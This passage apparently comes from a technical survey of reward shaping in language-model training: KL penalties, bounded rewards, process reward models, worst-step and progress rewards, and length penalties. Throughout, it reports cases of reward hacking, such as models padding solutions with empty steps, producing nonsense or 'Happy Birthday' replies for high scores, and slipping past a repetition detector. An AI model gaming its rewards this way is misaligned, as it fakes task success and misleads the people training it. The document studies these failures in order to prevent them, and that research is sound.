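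The penalty was meant partly to prevent this, but it helped less than its designers had hoped. Gao and colleagues trained with several penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. A stronger penalty stopped the model earlier on the same curve, much like ending training early. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, but warned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings.

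Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in these methods, and the formula above fitted it well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to Gao and colleagues' design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula also includes the amount of preference data the proxy learned from, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

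The formula for π\* shows how the penalty can fail. Suppose β is 1, ordinary answers score about 0, and the reference model writes a particular nonsense answer once in a million answers. If the reward model mistakenly scores the nonsense at 20, its weight is e²⁰/1,000,000, or about 485, against about 1 for all ordinary answers together. The best policy then writes the nonsense 99.8% of the time. If scores were capped at 5, the nonsense would appear about once in 7,000 answers.

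### Bounded and centred scores

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend limiting the score in this way. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the score r with

sigmoid( r − r_ref ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r_ref is the reward model's score for an answer the reference model gave to the same prompt. The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals the reward model's prediction of how often people would prefer the new answer to the reference answer.

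Fu and colleagues give two reasons for the bound. First, very high scores are the least reliable. In their tests, the predicted preference tracked the judgements of a separate language model up to about 0.8, but not beyond that. Second, large rewards disturb the *critic*, a network that estimates the return during some kinds of training. If its targets vary widely, its estimates become poor and the updates too large. Fu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the variance of the return, but at their discount factor of 0.999 the limit is a million, which is too loose to show that training is steadier. The evidence for that comes from their experiments.

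Centring starts training where the sigmoid is steepest, because the trained model begins as a copy of the reference model and its centred scores are therefore near zero. A rise in the centred score from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while a rise from 5 to 6 adds 0.004. Without centring, if a reward model's ordinary scores were around 6, all of training would take place on the flat part of the curve.

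Fu and colleagues call their method reward shaping, but it transforms the base reward instead of adding a potential. Subtracting r_ref alone would be harmless, since every answer to a prompt loses the same amount. The sigmoid preserves the ranking of individual answers but can reverse the ranking of policies by average score. Suppose one policy has a centred score of 10 on half its prompts and −2 on the rest, and another scores 2 on all of them. The first policy has the higher average, 4 against 2, but after the sigmoid its average is lower, 0.56 against 0.88.

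In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on about 33,000 examples. Their reward model matched the preference data about 70% of the time. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the results on two benchmarks. The length-adjusted win rates compare the trained model with the model before reinforcement learning.

| Treatment of the score | Win rate | Score from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench |
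|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50% | 4.56 |
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Cut off one standard deviation from its running average | 0% | 1.26 |
| Divided by its running standard deviation, after subtracting the average | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Logarithm of a centred sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Taken from an average of five reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
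| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the unchanged score ruined the model. One model trained this way was asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace and produced a string of impressive phrases with no meaning. Another was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, but it praised the Caribbean at length and gave no prices. Cutting off extreme scores also failed, perhaps because the limits moved up with the running average.

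The comparison probably overstates PAR's advantage. All methods used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005, which restrains a model much more when the score stays between 0 and 1 than when a raw score can rise far higher. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues kept the raw score and raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, and the win rate improved. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding if the stronger penalty kept the model from reaching the falling part of the curve before training ended. The table does not include the raw score with a well-chosen penalty.

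The bound and the penalty also work together. If an ordinary answer scores 5 points above the reference answer, its reward is 0.993, and a nonsensical answer can earn at most 0.007 more, however high its raw score. With a penalty coefficient of 0.005, and ignoring discounting, the best policy can raise the odds of the nonsensical answer against the ordinary one by a factor of about 4 at most. If the reward were the raw score, a one-point advantage would raise those odds by a factor of e²⁰⁰.

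In further tests on four models, PAR prevented several collapses when training used a critic. With an unchanged score, the win rate of the larger Gemma2-9B fell to zero. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic and compares each answer with others to the same prompt. On Llama3.1-8B, GRPO's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unchanged score and ended near 62% with PAR. A direct alignment method reached about 74% on the same model. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the unchanged score did slightly better than PAR, 84% against 81%.

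Language models supplied most of these judgements. Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on about three quarters of them, and with each other on 78%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best version a training run produces. It mainly gives the designer more time to stop training before the model gets worse.

### The penalty in recent training recipes

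According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, RLHF recipes still typically include the KL penalty, though it is sometimes weak. Ziegler and colleagues used coefficients of 0.03 and 0.1 for summaries, whereas Chu used 0.004. These coefficients aren't directly comparable because their effect depends on the scale of the scores.

When a model learns to reason through mathematics or code, a program can often check the final answer. Training then needs no learned reward model whose errors the model could exploit, so one of the original reasons for the penalty is much weaker. The penalty may also make it harder for the model to learn solutions that its starting version would almost never write. With β = 0.1, an answer that the reference model writes once in a million attempts needs a reward about 1.4 points higher than an answer it almost always writes for the two to become equally likely.

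*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the penalty on each token by how certain the starting model was at that point, so the trained model can depart more freely where the starting model was unsure. On addition problems, this did better than the standard penalty.

The penalty still has some use when the reward is less trustworthy. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studied training that rewards a model for its own certainty, without checking whether the code is right. Such training can collapse. The study found that a penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 moderately reduced the collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with no penalty.

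*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) says that its main test didn't need a penalty, but that researchers commonly add one for stability, fluency and protection against reward hacking. However, the best policy under the penalty still gives some probability to every answer that the reference model might give, so a model near the optimum can make bad outputs rarer only by giving up some penalised return. Coefficients of 0.1 and 1 made almost no difference in that test, and the trade-off became clear only at 10.

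Another option is to keep the penalty but replace the reference model at intervals, as *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does to keep training stable while leaving the policy room to improve. The penalty then limits how far the model moves between replacements, but not how far it moves in total. If each round of training reached the optimum and the resulting model became the next reference, every round would multiply the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. Five rounds at β = 0.5 would have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1, and the probability of the better answer in the earlier example would rise from 10% to over 99.9%.

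## Rewards for single steps of reasoning

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, a program can often compare its final answer with the correct one. This *outcome reward* is usually accurate but sparse. The model may write thousands of words before it receives any reward, and if the answer is wrong, the check doesn't identify which line contained the mistake. Researchers have therefore added a *process reward* for each step of the solution. The outcome reward is then the base reward, and the process reward is a shaping term. In a 2024 experiment, a model learned to collect process rewards by writing steps that did nothing to solve the problem.

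### How a network learns to score a step

An *outcome reward model* estimates whether a whole solution is correct, while a *process reward model* scores each step. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) explains that scoring steps is appealing because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. For example, a student who makes two sign errors that cancel out would pass a check of the final answer.

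Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) did much of the early work on process rewards. According to *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), both groups wanted these rewards to measure whether a step was mathematically correct and relevant. Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps one by one and trained a process reward model to predict the labels. Labelling by hand is too expensive on a large scale, so later researchers automated it.

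The automatic method tests whether the problem can still be solved from a given point. A program cuts a solution off after some step, has a language model complete it several times, and checks the final answers. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that measured over-optimisation, sampled eight completions per step in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They labelled a step correct if at least one of the eight reached the right answer.

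This rule is lenient. If each completion has a 30% chance of success, at least one of eight succeeds 94% of the time. If a mistake cuts the chance to 10%, the step still passes 57% of the time. An empty remark such as "let us look for the pattern" may not lower the chance at all, so it can easily get the same label as a step that makes progress.

### Why padding earned more than solving

Suppose a process reward model gives every step a score of 0.9, and training adds up the scores. A wrong solution padded to 20 steps earns 18 points. A correct solution in five steps earns 4.5 points for its steps and 1 for the right answer, or 5.5 in total. Even if the right answer were worth 10 points, the padded solution would earn more.

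Gao and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. They gave the process scores a weight of 1 and a correct answer a weight of 5, so six extra steps at 0.9 were worth more than solving the problem. The solutions grew longer and the number of steps rose sharply. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the model wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula" and "Solve" as separate steps, without doing any of them. The process reward model scored each of them above 0.9. Later steps were a single word or an emoji and still scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The return was 146.42, so the solution had at least 140 steps, because no step can score above 1.

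Adding empty steps of reasoning is more like the footballer staying beside the ball than the bicycle circling, because the model doesn't have to undo anything between steps. It never returns to an earlier state, since its text only gets longer. Any limit on its reward comes from the maximum length of an answer. Wang and colleagues, whose grid-world programs walked in circles for small rewards, likewise warn that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes.

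To confirm the cause, Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with nonsense or with copies of a middle step. The padded versions received much higher process rewards. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step didn't reliably reverse this. With a penalty of 0.5, for example, every step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.4 to the total.

### Clip and delta

Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from every score and replaces any positive result with zero:

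clipped score = min( r − η, 0 )

With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 earns nothing and a step that scores 0.2 receives a penalty of 0.6. The model can no longer gain reward by padding its reasoning with extra steps, but it can still avoid penalties by leaving out doubtful steps, including ones it needs.

*Delta* pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets nothing, because the answer check already covers it. For a solution of five steps, the process rewards add up to

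(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₄) + r₄ + 0 = r₁

Only the first step's score is left, no matter how long the solution is. The table applies both repairs to the two solutions above, with 1 point for a correct answer and a clip threshold of 0.8.

| Treatment of the scores | Wrong solution, 20 steps | Correct solution, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Added up | 18 | 5.5 |
| Clip | 0 | 1 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 1.9 |
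| Clip, then delta | 0 | 1 |

Neighbouring terms cancel in delta, as they do in potential-based shaping, but the term left over is the score of a step that the model wrote. In potential-based shaping, it is the potential of the starting state, which the learner doesn't choose. A model trained with delta can therefore gain from writing a better-scoring first line, though by less than 1 point, compared with 5 for a correct answer in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

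In training, delta still takes account of steps after the first, although the sum seems to imply that it ignores them. The usual algorithms credit a step only with the rewards from that step onwards, and from step k on, these add up to r_k plus the reward for the answer. The matching deduction of r_k is part of the previous step's reward, so it doesn't count against step k. Each step before the last is therefore credited with its own score once and with none of the later scores.

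This leaves a small incentive to put off finishing, because the last step gets no process reward while another ordinary step may get 0.9. Clipping the rewards beforehand removes the incentive, since a sound step then scores zero. That may be why the combination gave the highest accuracy when the model always wrote its most likely next token. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems.

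| Reward | Most likely token each time | Tokens drawn at random from the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Answer check only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| With an outcome reward model | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| With process rewards added up | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| With clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| With delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| With clip, then delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

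The model trained with unrepaired process rewards got worse after the first of five passes through the training data, so its figures come from that first pass. The outcome reward model made no difference, presumably because it only estimates what the answer check already measures.

The repairs prevented the damage, but they beat the answer check alone by only about 1 percentage point. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger and more specialised models. Clip followed by delta did better than the answer check alone in every case except the most-likely-token accuracy of Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct. The largest gain from before training to after was in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose accuracy with randomly sampled tokens rose from 53% to 81%. That figure overstates the improvement, because before training this model tended to produce strange characters when sampled. With the most likely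 tokens, its accuracy rose only from 83.30% to 83.38%.

### Counting only the worst step

In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained the reasoning model R1-Zero with rule-based rewards. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) write that DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. They also cite DeepSeek's paper to support the claim that there is a risk of reward hacking when a neural network supplies the rewards.

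Cheng and colleagues blamed summing the step scores more than the scores themselves. When people use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they usually rank each solution by its worst step, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. Cheng and colleagues applied the same rule in training. The value of a solution is its lowest step score, and every step up to and including the worst one receives that value. Later steps receive nothing. A wrong solution with 20 steps that each score 0.9 is then worth 0.9 instead of 18.

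They implemented this without rewriting the training algorithm. Each score is multiplied by a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

weight of step i = exp( −rᵢ/T ) / Σ exp( −rⱼ/T )

Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1, which puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. For three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted scores add up to about 0.1.

They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, the human labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, and used this reward model to train three language models on about 8,000 problems. In the runs that combined the process reward with an answer check, the check covered only a tenth of the problems. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

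| Language model | Before training | Answer check only | Worst-step process reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25 when the step scores were added together, and the model's average score had fallen to about 30% by training step 80. Under the worst-step rule, the process reward performed as well as the answer check and needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

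The result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weaker than it looks. The five scores behind the reported average of 49.3% actually average 48.3%, the same as for the answer check, so either one of the scores or the reported average is wrong. Nearly all of the gain from combining the two rewards came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 60% for either reward alone. On the other four benchmarks, each of the three methods averaged between 45% and 46%. For the other two models, the gain was spread more widely across benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues also reported results for the best saved version of each model, so any later decline would not appear in them.

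Qwen2.5-Math-7B declined later in training when it was trained on process rewards alone. At step 270, the process reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. Taking the minimum step reward can't prevent this, because a solution with one harmless sentence has no bad step. The process reward model scores each sentence without seeing what comes after it, so the score can't reflect that no solution follows. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented the decline during the run.

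Cheng and colleagues found two other ways a model can exploit process rewards. When the training added up the scores for each step, the model wrote about how to approach a problem without solving it, because planning steps tended to score higher than calculations that might be wrong. In another version, the training compared each step with an average that put longer solutions at a disadvantage, and the model put its whole solution into one very long step.

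The answer check also had a weakness. In a run with doubled process rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the answer reward when a detector flagged a solution as repetitive, but the model began producing kinds of repetition that the detector missed. The process reward model contributed to the failure too, because it did not give the repetitive solutions low scores.

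### Paying for progress

Setlur and colleagues proposed instead that a process reward should measure the change in the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. If a solver has a 40% chance of success before a step and a 60% chance after it, the step's reward is 0.2. A step that only restates the question and leaves the chance at 40% gets no reward, even if it sounds sensible.

In these terms, the chance of success is a potential function, and progress is the change in potential. Without discounting, the process rewards for a whole solution add up to the chance at the end minus the chance at the start. The chance at the end is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the chance at the start was 40%, every correct solution earns a total of 0.6 and every wrong one earns −0.4, regardless of length.

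In episodic tasks, the potential should be zero at the end. Here it isn't, but this does no harm because the final potential equals the base reward. The added rewards give a correct solution exactly 1 point more than a wrong one, so they only increase the weight of the answer check. This assumes the chances of success are known exactly, but in practice a network has to estimate them.

But if training credited each step with all later progress as well, the method would add little. From any point in a solution, the remaining progress rewards add up to the result of the answer check minus a number that the model can no longer affect. Setlur and colleagues therefore credit each step only with its own progress:

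credit for a step = Q + αA

Here Q is the trained model's chance of success after the step, and A is how much the step changes the chance of success for a separate solver, called the *prover*. The weight α sets how much A counts.

This rule doesn't guarantee policy invariance. Suppose the model being trained succeeds 50% of the time after step X, and the prover's chance of success hasn't changed. After step Y, the model succeeds only 40% of the time, but the prover's chance has risen by 0.2. With α = 1, Y gets a credit of 0.6 and X gets 0.5. Training then favours Y, even though the model currently does worse after it. This can be useful if the model later learns to continue from Y as well as the prover does, but harmful if it never does. Setlur and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the prover helps more when it distinguishes clearly between the model's possible steps,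 and less when its ratings of them conflict with the model's own chances of success.

The prover must be a different solver from the model being trained. If they are the same, the added term has no effect, because standard algorithms already compare the chance of success before and after each step. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can solve the problem after almost any step, good or bad. When Setlur and colleagues based the reward on a strong prover's chance of success, instead of the change in that chance, the trained model learned only to rephrase the question. Rephrasing left a solvable problem solvable and so earned a high score, like the empty steps in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

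One way to build a moderately strong prover is to let the trained model make K attempts and count a success if any attempt is right. Suppose one step leaves the model with a 20% chance of success and another leaves it with 10%. With one attempt, the gap is 10 percentage points. With four attempts, the chances are 59% and 34%, a gap of 25 points. With 32, they are almost 100% and 97%, a gap of about 3 points. When Setlur and colleagues used the scores to search among possible solutions, four attempts worked best for most models.

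Setlur and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, with the original versions as provers. The progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training. The smaller prover worked best for both models, although each trained model soon became better than its prover. According to the researchers, automatically labelled process rewards had previously improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2%.

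### Testing a claim of invariance

Because progress is a difference in potential, several papers from 2026 draw on the 1999 theorem. *TACO*, which trains models to use tools, measures whether a probe of the model gives the correct answer before and after the model uses a tool. The paper states the theorem with a potential of zero at the end, but calls it a soundness argument and not a guarantee, partly because its training algorithm rescales the rewards. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* describes an ideal potential that rises along a valid proof and collapses at the first error. It treats this as a model of good step rewards but claims no formal guarantee, since it doesn't assume that the true chances of success are known. *SHAPE* also starts from potential-based shaping but uses a discount factor that varies with length. The theorem doesn't cover this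 change because it requires the same discount factor as in the return.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim a full proof. They trained a reward model to judge the quality of a model's whole chain of reasoning, such as whether it is coherent and free of repetition. The training data consisted of 103,000 pairs of solutions, all with correct answers, so the score should measure the reasoning and not the result. They combined it with the answer check as follows:

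r = v × ( 1 − α + α × q )

Here v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the quality score after a sigmoid maps it to between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1. Zhang and colleagues state that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as the answer check alone.

That is false whenever a problem has two correct solutions of different quality. Suppose one has q = 0.9 and the other q = 0.3. The answer check alone gives both a reward of 1, so a model that writes either one is optimal. The combined reward gives them 0.98 and 0.86, so only a model that always writes the better one is optimal.

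The proof fails because the potential need not be zero at the end of the solution. Zhang and colleagues treat the quality bonus as a potential and add up its changes over the tokens. The potential of the prompt is zero, so the sum equals the bonus of the finished solution, discounted for its length. Müller and Kudenko call a potential of zero at the end the only requirement on potentials in tasks of finite length. If Zhang and colleagues had met it, the bonus would have cancelled out completely and given the model no reason to prefer better reasoning.

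The second half of their proof repeats the argument from the Bellman equation, which subtracts the potential from the value of every state. No rewards remain after the last token, so the value there must be zero in both the original and the shaped task. Subtracting a nonzero potential makes it nonzero, so the equation no longer describes the shaped task. The potential also isn't a function of the current state, because it is positive only if the final answer will be correct, and an unfinished solution doesn't yet determine that.

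A weaker claim does hold, that every optimal policy for the combined reward is also optimal for the answer check. Every correct solution earns at least 0.8 and every wrong one earns 0, so a model that maximises the combined reward will always answer correctly when a problem has a correct solution. However, some policies that were optimal for the answer check alone are no longer optimal for the combined reward.

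This depends on the base reward being either 0 or 1. Suppose a grader instead gave 1 for a complete solution and 0.9 for one with a small error. With the same formula, the flawed solution could earn almost 0.9 if its reasoning scored well, while a complete solution with a poor quality score might earn only slightly more than 0.8. Training would then favor the flawed solution. Multiplying by v also matters, because if the designer added the quality score to wrong answers too, a model could earn reward for elegant reasoning on problems it had failed to solve.

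Even with a reward of 0 or 1, the weaker claim covers only optimal policies. Suppose one model solves 90% of problems with a quality score of 0.1, and another solves 80% with a score of 0.9. With α = 0.2, their average rewards are 0.74 and 0.78, so the less accurate model ranks higher. But under the formula with this α, a model can't improve its average reward while losing more than a fifth of its correct answers.

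The training algorithm can also make the quality score count for more than α suggests. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward for a prompt's answers from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. If half the answers are correct and earn 1 while the wrong ones earn 0, the correct answers end up at +1 and the wrong ones at −1. If all the answers are correct, but half earn 0.98 and half earn 0.86, the results are also +1 and −1. The quality score therefore determines the whole update on problems the model always solves. The answer check alone would give no signal on these problems, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to provide one.

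Their experiments support the method better than the proof does. They trained three models and averaged each model's results separately for mathematics and for other, mostly scientific, benchmarks. The quality score beat the answer check alone in all six averages, by 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points. An existing process reward model, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, used in the same formula, also beat the answer check in all six, but by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, and the smallest of these gains could easily be chance.

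These recent results favour process rewards and differ sharply from the collapse that Gao and colleagues saw when they added step scores without a limit. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, a wrong solution earns nothing however many good steps it contains, and a correct one can't earn more than 1 point. These two rules probably explain much of the difference, although the two groups also used different reward models, training data and algorithms.

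## Rewards and penalties for length, language and format

Language models often write longer answers after reinforcement learning, even when no part of the reward mentions length. This can happen because the reward model or the training algorithm favours long answers. Designers have responded with explicit penalties for length, and they can add rewards for the language or format of an answer in the same way. Some of these terms help the model learn. Others are meant to change the best policy, because they reflect something the designer wants for its own sake, such as answers that take less compute to produce.

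### Reward models that preferred long answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on three tasks, each with its own reward model. They then sorted the answers into 20-token length bands and compared the rewards before and after training within each band, so that any remaining gain could not come from length.

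They also trained models on a reward that depended only on length:

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

An answer of the target length earns a reward of 1, and an answer half that length earns 0.5. The win rates in the table compare each trained model with the model before reinforcement learning.

| Task | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of the reward gain not due to length | Win rate after RLHF | Win rate with the length-only reward |
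|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (WebGPT) | 100 and 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 and 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversation | 59 and 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

The technical answers were already close to the maximum length before training, which may explain why length contributed less there. Language models judged the comparisons, and they may favour long answers too. But length alone doesn't explain the win rates. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the original WebGPT model and kept the longest, the win rate was only 48%, even though these answers were longer than those from the model trained only on length. Without a KL penalty, the model trained only on length won 53% of comparisons instead of 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty kept the model from filling space with repetition, so it had to add detail.

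The reward model itself was biased toward length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, a reward model trained on them agreed with people's choices 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5%. Chance agreement is 50%, so the original model may have learned little besides length.

Subtracting a penalty for length from the reward didn't work well either. In two of the three tasks, training with the penalty failed to raise the reward. In the conversation task, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred these answers to those from ordinary RLHF in only 44% of comparisons.

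### A division that made wrong answers longer

A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem gives the same reward whatever the length of the solution. Yet the solutions written by DeepSeek's R1-Zero grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that the training algorithm, GRPO, may account for part of the growth.

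For each question, GRPO samples a group of G answers. It rescales their rewards by the group's mean and standard deviation, and the result for answer i is its *advantage*, Aᵢ. If we leave out the KL penalty and the limits on the size of each update, training then maximises the average of

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ uᵢₜ Aᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i, and uᵢₜ is the probability that the updated model gives to token t divided by the probability the model gave it when writing the answer. The bias comes from the factor 1/Lᵢ.

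Suppose half the answers in a group are right, so right answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. Each token in a wrong answer receives a weight of −0.005 if the answer has 200 tokens and −0.0005 if it has 2,000, so training discourages each token of the longer answer a tenth as strongly. A model that is often wrong therefore tends to write longer wrong answers. Among right answers, the same weighting favours short ones.

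The designer added no shaping term here, but the effect is like dividing every answer's advantage by its length. Someone who inspected only the reward function would not find the cause.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), replaces 1/Lᵢ with a constant and drops the division by the standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. With both algorithms, answers at first grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this later growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy.

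Liu and colleagues also found the division in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of language model training, where dividing by length does no harm because every text fills a window of the same length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports their explanation for longer answers with a separate experiment. A model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than one trained only on right answers.

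Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such problems, states that these questions get larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only of the rarer kind of answer. If a tenth of the answers are right, the average size of an advantage is 0.6, compared with 1 for an even split. Without the division, the figures would be 0.18 and 0.5. The division therefore raises the hard question's weight from 36% to 60% of the evenly split question's.

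### Putting a price on length

Every token costs computing time, so a designer may want short answers for their own sake. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a simple formula for such a preference. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right answer of L tokens earns

1 − cL

where c is the price of a token. Policy invariance would defeat the purpose of this term, because the designer wants the model to prefer a short solution to a long one. The question is what else the term changes.

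A length penalty can change how often the model is right. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 minus a penalty c for each token, and a wrong answer earns 0. A short attempt takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds 80% of the time, while a careful one takes 4,000 and succeeds 90% of the time. When c is 0.00001, the careful attempt earns more on average, 0.864 against 0.792. When c is 0.0001, the short attempt earns more, 0.72 against 0.54. The best policy switches when c is about 0.000036, so a designer who sets c also decides how much accuracy to give up for shorter answers.

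If the length penalty is too high, a long but correct solution receives almost no reward. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) warns that the model then stops writing such solutions, and that its accuracy collapses once its answers become too short for its level of ability. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) describes training runs in which the penalty came to dominate and accuracy gradually fell.

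GRPO can also cancel the designer's choice of penalty size, as it did the weight of the quality score in the previous section. When the model always answers a question correctly, even a tiny penalty determines the whole update. Dr. GRPO avoids this because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small penalty produces small advantages.

*Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a length penalty reducing accuracy. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model with 30 billion parameters solved 60% of the problems using 6,595 tokens on average. A version trained with a length penalty used 15% fewer tokens (5,599) but solved only 51.25%.

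A fixed price treats easy and hard questions alike. The method in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead compares each answer with the median length of the correct answers to the same question. Answers below the median pay nothing, and longer ones pay in proportion to the excess:

penalty = λ × (L − median) / median

With λ = 0.2 and a median of 1,000 tokens, an answer of 1,500 tokens loses 0.1. Hard questions have a higher median, so their answers can be longer before they are penalized. The pressure to write less never quite ends, because some correct answers are always longer than the median unless all are the same length, and the median falls as the model learns to write less. The method applies most of the penalty to the steps that contributed least.

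Users can also set the length themselves. *L1* (2025) describes a model trained to keep to a token count given in the prompt. It controlled length better than earlier methods, with accuracy on mathematics up to 20 percentage points higher. Because the length is part of the user's request, the term that rewards it belongs in the base reward.

### A gradual penalty near the limit

Training runs usually cut off answers that reach a maximum length. A cut-off answer has no final result, so it normally counts as wrong even if the reasoning was sound. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, treats this as noise in the reward and replaces the sudden penalty with a gradual one.

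The recipe gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then adds a length term:

- 0 up to 16,384 tokens
- (16,384 − L) / 4,096 for lengths L between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1 beyond that

A right answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5, and one that just fits within the limit earns 0. Both scores are higher than the −1 for a short wrong answer, so extra length within the limit is always worthwhile if it guarantees a right answer.

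A long attempt that is uncertain to succeed may have a lower average reward than giving up. If a model expects to need 18,432 tokens and has a probability p of succeeding, its average reward is 2p − 1.5. Giving up at once earns −1, which is better if p is below 25%. Near the length limit, a full attempt is better only if p is above 50%. The length penalty may steady training, but it also rewards giving up early on the hardest problems.

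On AIME 2024, the penalty raised the score of a model with 32 billion parameters from 38% to 41%. An earlier change to the same recipe, which ignored cut-off answers, had raised it from 30% to 36%. The changes were added one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order. The results table gives accuracy but not the penalty's effect on length.

*DAPO* also repairs GRPO's length bias, but differently from Dr. GRPO. It averages the loss over all the tokens in a group of answers, so every token has the same base weight. This raised the score by only 1 point, but the ByteDance team found that it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier.

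### The cosine reward

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, wanted models to write long solutions when needed without running out of space. They first trained two models to imitate a stronger model's long solutions, then used reinforcement learning with 1 point for each correct answer. In both models, solutions grew until they reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens. Many then ended without an answer, and accuracy fell, at one point to nearly zero. The developers of the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 had also noticed that length could become unstable.

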